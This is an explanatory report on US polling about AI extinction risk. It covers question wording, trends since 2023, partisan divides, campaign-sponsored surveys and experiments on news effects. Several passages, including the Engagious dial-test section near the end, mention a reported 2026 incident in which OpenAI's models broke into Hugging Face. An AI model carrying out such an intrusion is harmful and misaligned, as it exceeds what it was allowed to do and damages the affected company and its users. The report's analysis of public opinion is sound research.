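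The margin of error also doesn't cover errors that come from the questions. In early April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Earlier in the poll, people had answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted an open letter about "profound risks". After some critics suggested that this had influenced the answers, YouGov asked another 1,000 people. It moved the question about the letter, let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed eight other possible causes of extinction. In this second poll, 46% were again very or somewhat concerned.

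The second poll also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it added their critics' objections. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 330 people saw each version, so chance alone could produce a seven-point gap, and the test could easily have missed a modest effect. YouGov's larger poll, taken shortly after the letter came out, had found 69% support with the version that mentioned technology leaders, so timing may have mattered more than wording.

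### What "concerned" means

A person's concern about an event depends on how likely they think it is and how bad it would be, and pollsters can't separate the two afterwards. In YouGov's smaller 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%.

People also express concern fairly easily. A quarter of the same respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. Fewer were concerned about human extinction in general (43%) than about extinction from AI (46%) or nuclear weapons (66%), which is inconsistent, since either would be a case of human extinction. YouGov suggested that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

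A question about likelihood is stricter, but its result depends on the answer scale. "Somewhat likely" can mean 20% to one person and 60% to another. Pollsters can avoid this by asking for a number, as Rethink Priorities (2023) did when it asked 2,444 American adults about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50. Such answers could be compared with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. The public's numbers are still rough, because few people have worked out such a probability. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, even AI researchers' answers changed with the wording of the question.

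Ranking shows how a worry compares with others. AI came fifth of nine in YouGov's 2023 list of possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A pollster can also ask voters to rank AI among ordinary political issues such as prices and health care, where a danger that has not happened yet is much less likely to rank high.

A newspaper could describe the same person as alarmed, sceptical or indifferent about AI risk, depending on which poll question it reports. Suppose a nurse consistently thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in her lifetime. She could tell one pollster that she is very concerned, another that the risk is moderate, and a third that extinction is not likely. If a fourth asked for her two most important issues, she might name rent and hospital staffing.

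### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI and human survival in the month when extinction was the lead story on the evening news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported Politico's poll, run by the London firm Public First. Others include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The AP-NORC poll described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covered human control of AI and did not mention extinction.

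| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September, US adults | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
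| YouGov | September, US adults by ideology | How concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults from a random panel | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, US adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned |

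The widely repeated figure of 63% is the sum of the top three answers in Politico's poll. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported 63%, while The Express Tribune rounded it to "about two-thirds". A reader who saw both could easily have thought they came from two different polls.

Quinnipiac's question was the easiest to agree with, because it set no date and asked only about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race. Politico's total counts "moderate" as a yes. Without it, 37% saw a significant risk or thought the outcome almost certain, which is close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. That may be a coincidence, but both polls suggest that somewhat more than a third of Americans were seriously worried and another quarter to a third were uneasy.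 The ten-point gap between 73% and 63% is too large to be explained by chance. Wording is the most likely reason, although the polls also differed in date and method.

"Almost certain" is ambiguous. Talking Points Memo took it to mean that 17% of Americans thought humanity's demise was almost certain, while Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote that this group was almost certain AI "could" wipe everyone out. The second reading is weaker, because someone can be sure that a disaster is possible and still doubt that it will happen.

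Landymore's article gave the figures correctly, including the 22% who saw a very small risk or none, but its headline was inaccurate because nobody in the poll had said they were terrified. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported "at least a moderate risk" as fear, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) did the same with Quinnipiac's "somewhat concerned". When YouGov (2026) let people choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, in a poll that spring, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

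Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more: 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The survival question did not specify how AI would threaten anyone, so the 73% who were concerned can include people who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus as well as people who fear a machine takeover. A viewer of that month's news might have thought the figure counted only the second group. The answers also don't show how strongly people feel, since someone who worries almost equally about both dangers still has to pick one.

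Questions about what to do varied just as much. Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many who chose Politico's pause would probably have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

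### Has concern grown since 2023?

Comparable figures over several years are rare, as Our World in Data observed, because most survey questions are asked only once. One of the few questions YouGov has repeated is whether people are concerned that AI could end the human race. The share who were concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November, when YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

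Concern about extinction fell for more than a year after the 2023 warnings, then rose again. Gallup (2026) found a similar dip with a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share therefore rose sharply if measured from 2025 but barely changed if measured from 2023.

YouGov's September results by ideology suggest that concern about extinction has since passed its 2023 level. In that poll, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned. If the share of moderates was between those figures, and the groups were about as large as in YouGov's other recent polls, the overall figure would be between 49% and 55%.

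Answers to other questions changed at different times. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, well before the September headlines. (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called this an 11% increase, but it is 11 percentage points, or a 25% increase.) The share was practically the same in late September, at 53%. The share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests also grew from 37% to 47% over the year to March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

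Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In June 2026, 52% said it did, compared with 50% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). The newer figure alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so this is no clear change, and Pew had already found 52% in 2023. Pew's article *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) was still correct to report that Americans had become more worried over the years, because concern had jumped shortly before 2023.

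Different worries about AI seem to have followed different trends. General unease about AI in daily life was high by 2023 and stayed high. Concern about extinction dipped and then recovered, and the expectation of personal harm grew during 2025. A headline about Americans "turning against AI" combines these trends.

### Liberals and conservatives

The largest change since 2023 is that liberals have become more likely than conservatives to be worried. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

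Survey results for subgroups can be unreliable because some groups are small. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives detailed results for a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, which included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans but only 55 Hispanic respondents. The margin of error for those 55 is more than 13 points even before weighting, which is too large to support a headline about what Hispanic voters think of AI.

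Ideological groups are larger. The tables from the May poll by CBS News and YouGov show 556 liberals and 643 conservatives among about 2,060 adults. If YouGov had that many liberals both in 2023 and in 2026, the margin of error for the change would be:

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 556 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 556) ≈ 5.8 percentage points

Adjusting for weighting, using Annenberg's design effect of 1.67, raises this margin of error to about 7.5 points. The rise among liberals was 19 points, which would be well beyond chance even if both samples had been half as large and the margin about 10.5 points. The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in 2026 is also much too large to be due to sampling error.

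The claim that conservatives did not change is less secure. The same calculation gives a margin of about seven points for them, so their concern could have risen by as much as six points or fallen by as much as eight. YouGov also did not follow the same individuals. Some people who called themselves moderate in 2023 may call themselves liberal now, and if they were more worried than average, they would raise the liberal figure without changing their minds about AI.

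Other polls also find more concern among Democrats than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in mid-September. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". The party gap is therefore wider on how serious the risks are than on whether there is much risk at all.

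*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a blog's copy of a Pew text, reports that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats on Pew's question since 2021, until the two parties drew level at 50% and 51% in June 2025. Democrats have since become the more worried party on several measures, although right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones up to 2024. The parties remain closer on solutions. Most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was important, and about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI.

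### Do voters care?

Pollsters measure salience, meaning how important a subject is to people compared with other subjects, by asking them to name the most important problems. A poll that asks only about AI can't measure this. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

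A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not choose it as a political priority. About 2% expected extinction and chose AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. The difference may be due to rounding, so believing that AI would end humanity had little connection with treating it as a political priority.

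One explanation is that many people tell pollsters extinction is likely without believing it the way they believe that rents are rising. The figure for alien invasions supports this. Another is that they expect extinction in the distant future. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51% thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but 18% thought so about the next ten years. Voters may also think politicians can't do anything about it. A truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* to Ortutay and Sanders told them he had no control over how AI would turn out, and that his main worry was losing his job.

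Saying that voters don't care about AI overstates the result, though. A voter allowed only two choices may rank AI third, and one who fears that AI will take his job may choose the economy. The survey also came before the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so its 6% figure may be out of date.

Questions without a trade-off make AI look far more important. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac asked about a trade-off within AI policy, and International Business Times reported that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% chose innovation. A politician could infer from these answers that voters would like AI regulation, but not that they would vote for a candidate because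 of it.

### Experts, AI companies and the public

People who work on AI are much more enthusiastic about it than the public is. In 2024 Pew surveyed American adults and about 1,000 American AI experts, whom it found through academic conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 15% of the experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited.

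Company staff also expect faster progress than the public. In August 2026, Anthropic polled its own employees and American adults for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. The staff have more information about that future but also a financial stake in it, and the employees who didn't respond may have been less sure.

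Neither survey shows that insiders are less worried about extinction than the public. Someone can be excited about AI in medicine and still think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, as Hubinger's post suggests. In AI Impacts' larger survey, more than a third of the researchers who replied put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Pollsters have mostly asked the public about concern instead of probabilities, so the two groups can't be compared well.

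The closest comparison is a YouGov survey from early 2026 about technology in general. It found that 41% of all Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, as were 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry. The second group would include people who have never worked on AI, so the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people less afraid of it. At the end of 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of Americans overall. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age explains part of this gap, because young people use the tools more and were twice as likely as people over 65 to be concerned. Despite the higher concern among frequent users,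 51% of weekly users in June 2025 expected AI to have a positive effect on society.

In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders meant their extinction warnings, while only 26% thought the leaders gave them to make their products look more powerful or important, as critics often claim. However, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

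### Other countries

Americans are unusually wary of AI. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about it. In the median country, 34% were. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

The question was about AI in daily life, so the answers don't show whether South Koreans also worry less about extinction. Words such as "concerned" may also be stronger in one language than another, though probably not by enough to explain a 34-point gap. Piper and Pearman found that North American news articles were more cautionary about AI than those from China, India and the Middle East, which fits the American result. But the coverage could be a result of public concern as easily as a cause of it.

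English-language news should therefore not use the American polls to represent world opinion, as it often does. Concern has been growing elsewhere too. After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in Britain.

### Polls that campaigns pay for

Many polls on AI come from organisations that want to change policy, and critics suspect them of asking leading questions. In *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, 63% of adults agreed that AI could be dangerous in the next few years. The question gave examples of the danger, including "nuclear weapons or blackmailing users", and asked only whether AI "could be used" in such ways. The result therefore shows that most adults thought such dangers were possible after reading examples of them.

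Other campaign polls give respondents an argument before the question. The AI Policy Institute, which says it educates politicians and the public about an urgent need for action on AI, asks questions that include background information and passages on what "supporters say". Its *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full questionnaire. Such passages can be useful, because few people have an opinion on ideas like licensing large AI models until somebody explains them. But the poll then measures what people think just after hearing an explanation that most voters will never hear.

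Campaigns can also overstate the quality of their samples. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 and 2023 open letters, published a survey of 2,000 adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose notes describe all respondents as "randomly selected". The pollster reached them by text message and through a panel, and a random sample from a panel represents the country only if the panel does. The institute was more cautious about its survey of 1,004 likely voters. *AI Principles* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 points, where the formula for a simple random sample would have given 3.1.

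Campaigners can fairly reply that independent pollsters get similar results. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, a drawback that a campaign might have left out of its question. The news agency AP found large majorities in favour of human control of AI. YouGov's 2023 experiment suggests that a one-sided introduction changes support for a pause by only a few points. The AI Policy Institute publishes its questions and detailed tables, as it did with *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), so reporters can check them.

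The reply works for the general finding that Americans want AI regulated. It is weaker for the exact percentages and for particular bills, on which there may be no independent poll. It also doesn't address selective publication. A campaign or an AI company can commission ten questions and publicise only the three with the most favourable results, and a reporter who receives only the press release can't tell.

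A campaign that wanted to convince sceptics could repeat YouGov's experiment with a larger sample. It would give a random half of the respondents its usual introduction before the question, give the other half the question alone, and publish both results. With 2,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about four points, allowing for weighting, would show that the introduction had influenced the answers.

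## Do news coverage and campaigns change what people think?

Researchers have found in several experiments that people often answer questions about AI risk differently right after reading about it. But researchers rarely ask again a week or a month later, so it is hard to say how much of the change lasts. In September 2026, when the risk of extinction from AI led the evening news, Americans answered one regular poll question about AI almost exactly as they had in March.

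### Why cause is hard to show

A poll may find that people who follow AI news are more worried than others, but that doesn't mean the news worried them. People who are already worried may look for worrying stories, and editors may run more of those stories because readers want them.

The effect of news coverage is also hard to isolate because much else changes at the same time. In Quinnipiac University polls, more Americans expected harm from AI in their daily lives in March 2026 than in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who had used it to research something rose from 37% to 51%. News stories, personal experience and politicians' statements could each explain part of the change in opinion, but the polls can't separate their effects.

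People may not have been judging only from their own experience. The share who thought AI affected their daily lives a lot was 21% in both years. In March 2026, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, while more than 70% expected it to reduce jobs in general. Someone who feels safe at work but expects other people to lose their jobs probably got that idea from something other than their own experience. The source could be the news, but it could also be friends or social media.

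Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with a nationally representative panel of 1,205 Americans in 2020. Among people who started with the same level of support for AI, those who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive, on a five-point scale, than those who hardly followed it. News at the time presented AI as social progress more often than as a danger (55% of coverage against 33%), so the result fits the idea that people move towards the message they see most.

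But the link depended on how much science fiction people watched. Among those who watched little or none, following technology news made almost no difference to their support for AI. Among regular viewers, those who also followed technology news were about half a point more supportive than those who didn't. Brewer and colleagues thought that favourable news might lead viewers to see fictional machines more kindly. It is also possible that technology enthusiasts like both technology news and science fiction, and would have supported AI without either.

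News can also make people more positive and more worried about AI at the same time. In the 2020 survey, people who followed technology news were more likely than others to mention AI's benefits when asked for their thoughts about it, and also more likely to mention its dangers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a later study in which following AI news could produce both trust and fear. Having both reactions is reasonable for someone who has read that AI can spot tumours and forge voices. A poll question that offers only "more harm" or "more good" as answers would not capture this mix of views.

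A survey experiment tests whether reading something changes people's answers by randomly assigning what they read. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in everything except the reading, so a difference in their answers must come from the reading. But participants read whatever the researcher gives them, usually once and without a rival message. At home, they might have skipped the article or seen the president call it a hoax soon afterwards.

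### Do extinction stories reduce concern about present harms?

The largest experiments on messages about AI risk tested the criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran the three experiments between February and June 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited different people for each experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

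One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few lines of introductory text. A second group read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. If those headlines distracted people from present harms, the effects in the last seven rows should be negative.

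| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
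| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value under 0.05 seriously, but running many tests produces some low values by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P values correct for this.

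The extinction headlines raised readers' average rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a step. This effect is modest, but readers saw only five headlines. The evidence was weaker on the ten-point scale.

For present harms, six of the seven effects are positive, although only one is clearly more than chance. The exception is from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. After adjustment, this drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in the third experiment and found a small rise instead. Their figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so if reading about extinction does distract people from present harms, the effect is likely to be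 slight.

The paper's title therefore goes slightly further than its results support. The text concludes, more exactly, that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

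In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, so they may not have been picturing the end of humanity.

### What is left of the distraction argument

These experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, that readers who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about biased software. But rating scales let people report high concern about every danger without choosing between them. Someone can rate both dangers eight out of ten but have time to write to her representative about only one. Hoes and Gilardi also included rankings and a petition in the earlier experiments, but in the published paper they judge the distraction argument by the separate ratings.

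Critics such as Lennard were mostly worried about institutions, whose time and money are more plainly limited. A parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year can't add one on superintelligence without dropping another or working longer. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but considers the question still open for funding, expertise, regulators' attention and how institutions set their agendas. The experiments also don't test the steps that Swoboda and colleagues distinguished, such as whether talk of extinction increases investment or gives technology executives more influence over policy.

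Judging by the content analyses, newsrooms gave existential risk too little coverage up to late 2024 for it to have displaced much else, though it may have done so in September 2026.

### Experiments with articles, videos and talks

Most other experiments have also found that alarming material makes people more alarmed, at least for a few minutes. An early one, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, used the 2020 survey to compare a message presenting AI as social progress with one presenting it as a Pandora's box. People who saw the hopeful message supported AI more. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves, but support was lowest among people who saw them with the frightening text. Critics who object to robot pictures in news stories may therefore be right mainly when the article is also frightening.

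In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of existential risks, tested the effect of real news articles and videos. It ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Before and after seeing the coverage, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

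The video study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from the test itself. Participants gave a number, watched a video about extinction and gave the number again, so they could easily guess what the researcher hoped to see. In a small pilot by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Both results suggest that people had not settled their views on the subject, but they are less useful for estimating how many people would change their minds after reading a newspaper article.

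In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin interviewed Soares and raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members, about half of those present, gave before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

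The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people had to choose between wide bands and the median moved into the next one. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answers. Among the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer and none a lower one. Among the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the objections, such as the point that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would, but two people are too few to show that.

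This survey had no control group either, and the speaker was one of its authors. It is better evidence of who attends such events. The audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Talks like this may mostly reach people who already agree with the speaker, although this one seems to have affected newcomers most.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less confidence in safety tests. For AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor was about 147,000, which means the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it hadn't. This is overwhelming evidence of a change,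 but it doesn't show that the change was large.

The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, although one would expect such articles to affect that topic most. The finding about safety tests is also less certain than it seems. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety tests before and after the reading, to avoid repetition, and that change could explain some of the drop.

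The main part of their experiment is relevant to the dispute over whether AI can "go rogue". Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some read ordinary journalistic language about how models "think" and make decisions, while others read a version edited to remove such words. The two versions had nearly the same effect on readers' views, including whom to blame when AI causes harm. The experiment did not test the word "rogue" itself, and years of reading such language might have an effect that one sitting does not. Still, following AP's advice on wording probably won't change readers' opinions much, though it may make articles more accurate.

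### How long do the effects last?

None of these experiments measured opinions again later. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but newer persuasion studies have found that a smaller share persists.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a language model, and 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when the researchers measured it again. The effect of talking to a human persuader fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

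So between about 5% and 42% of the effect survived. If the same share of the Observatory's 6.8-point rise lasted, between 0.4 and 2.9 points would be left. This is only a rough guide, because a conversation about politics is different from a video about extinction.

It also leaves out repetition. A person in an experiment reads about extinction once, while someone who watched the news in September 2026 heard about it for weeks. Repeated stories might make the effect last, or viewers might get used to them.

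### The test of autumn 2026

That month is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how coverage of extinction affects public opinion. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how AI would affect their daily lives, and 55% expected more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. In its poll published on 30 September, after the resignation, the executives' appeal and the president's reply, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good.

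The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's was about the same, the margin for the change between them is 3.3 × √2, or 4.7 points. The share expecting harm could therefore have changed by anywhere from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. A small increase is possible, but another jump like the previous year's 11 points is not.

The most likely explanation is that the question was about daily life rather than extinction. A person can decide that AI may kill everyone in ten years without changing her mind about whether it helps her at work. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would have been a better test, but its March release has no earlier figure to compare with the 73% who were concerned in September.

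People may also have moved in opposite directions after Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax. If some of his supporters became less worried and some of his opponents more worried, the national figure would hardly change. Or the people whom frightening news could persuade may already have been persuaded during the previous year's jump.

Another possibility is that fewer people heard the news than journalists imagine. In July and August 2026, most participants in focus groups about AI held by the research firm Engagious had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face. The story was much bigger by mid-September, but most adults may not have seen the coverage even though it led the evening news.

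A different measure did change. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many mention AI without any prompting. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results:

| Survey | Share who mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
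| December 2025 | 24% |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% |

With 300 people in each survey, the last rise, of ten points, is larger than chance would normally produce. But the participants came from Prolific, whose users are more liberal and educated than Americans overall, so the headline's "US public" is too broad. Liberals' concern about extinction has grown much more than conservatives' since 2023, so the national rise may be smaller. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful and puts more weight on the trend.

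Agenda setting could explain both results. The coverage may have made people more likely to think of AI when they thought about extinction, without changing what they expected AI to do to their own lives. The Observatory offers a personal suspicion that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer", along with the media attention, caused the rise. The effects of the events and the coverage can't be separated, because the attack on Hugging Face was both an event and a news story. The attack also happened between Quinnipiac's two polls, so even a large change in answers to the harm question would not have shown that journalists caused it.

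### What safety groups have tried

Campaigners about AI risk have used open letters, books, talks and their own news sites. The 2023 extinction statement got a lot of press attention, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that it increased public interest in regulation. Online searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search figures are an imperfect measure of interest, because someone who has just read a story in the news may not need to look it up.

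Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI. In October 2025 they and their colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set, so nobody could rate every message as important. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

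They offer three explanations from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast something that keeps doubling will grow, and they pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. Each is plausible, but the test doesn't show which explains the result. It also measured which messages people found compelling, and someone who picks a message on a screen may never act on it, even by signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but tended to treat retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

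A theme's score can also depend on a single sentence. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, written as if by someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. The extinction theme might have scored higher with better messages.

This result is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's, since headlines about extinction can raise concern a little and still be a poor way to get people to act. Similarly, a quarter of voters told pollsters that extinction was likely but did not make AI a priority.

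Trippenbach and colleagues do, however, credit films such as *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, with making the public care more about an issue, even though nuclear war is also an existential threat. They argue that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, whereas an AI takeover had no precedent. If they are right, a real AI incident should make the danger easier to believe.

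The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) give some support to that idea. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The first script asked conservatives and liberals to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified.

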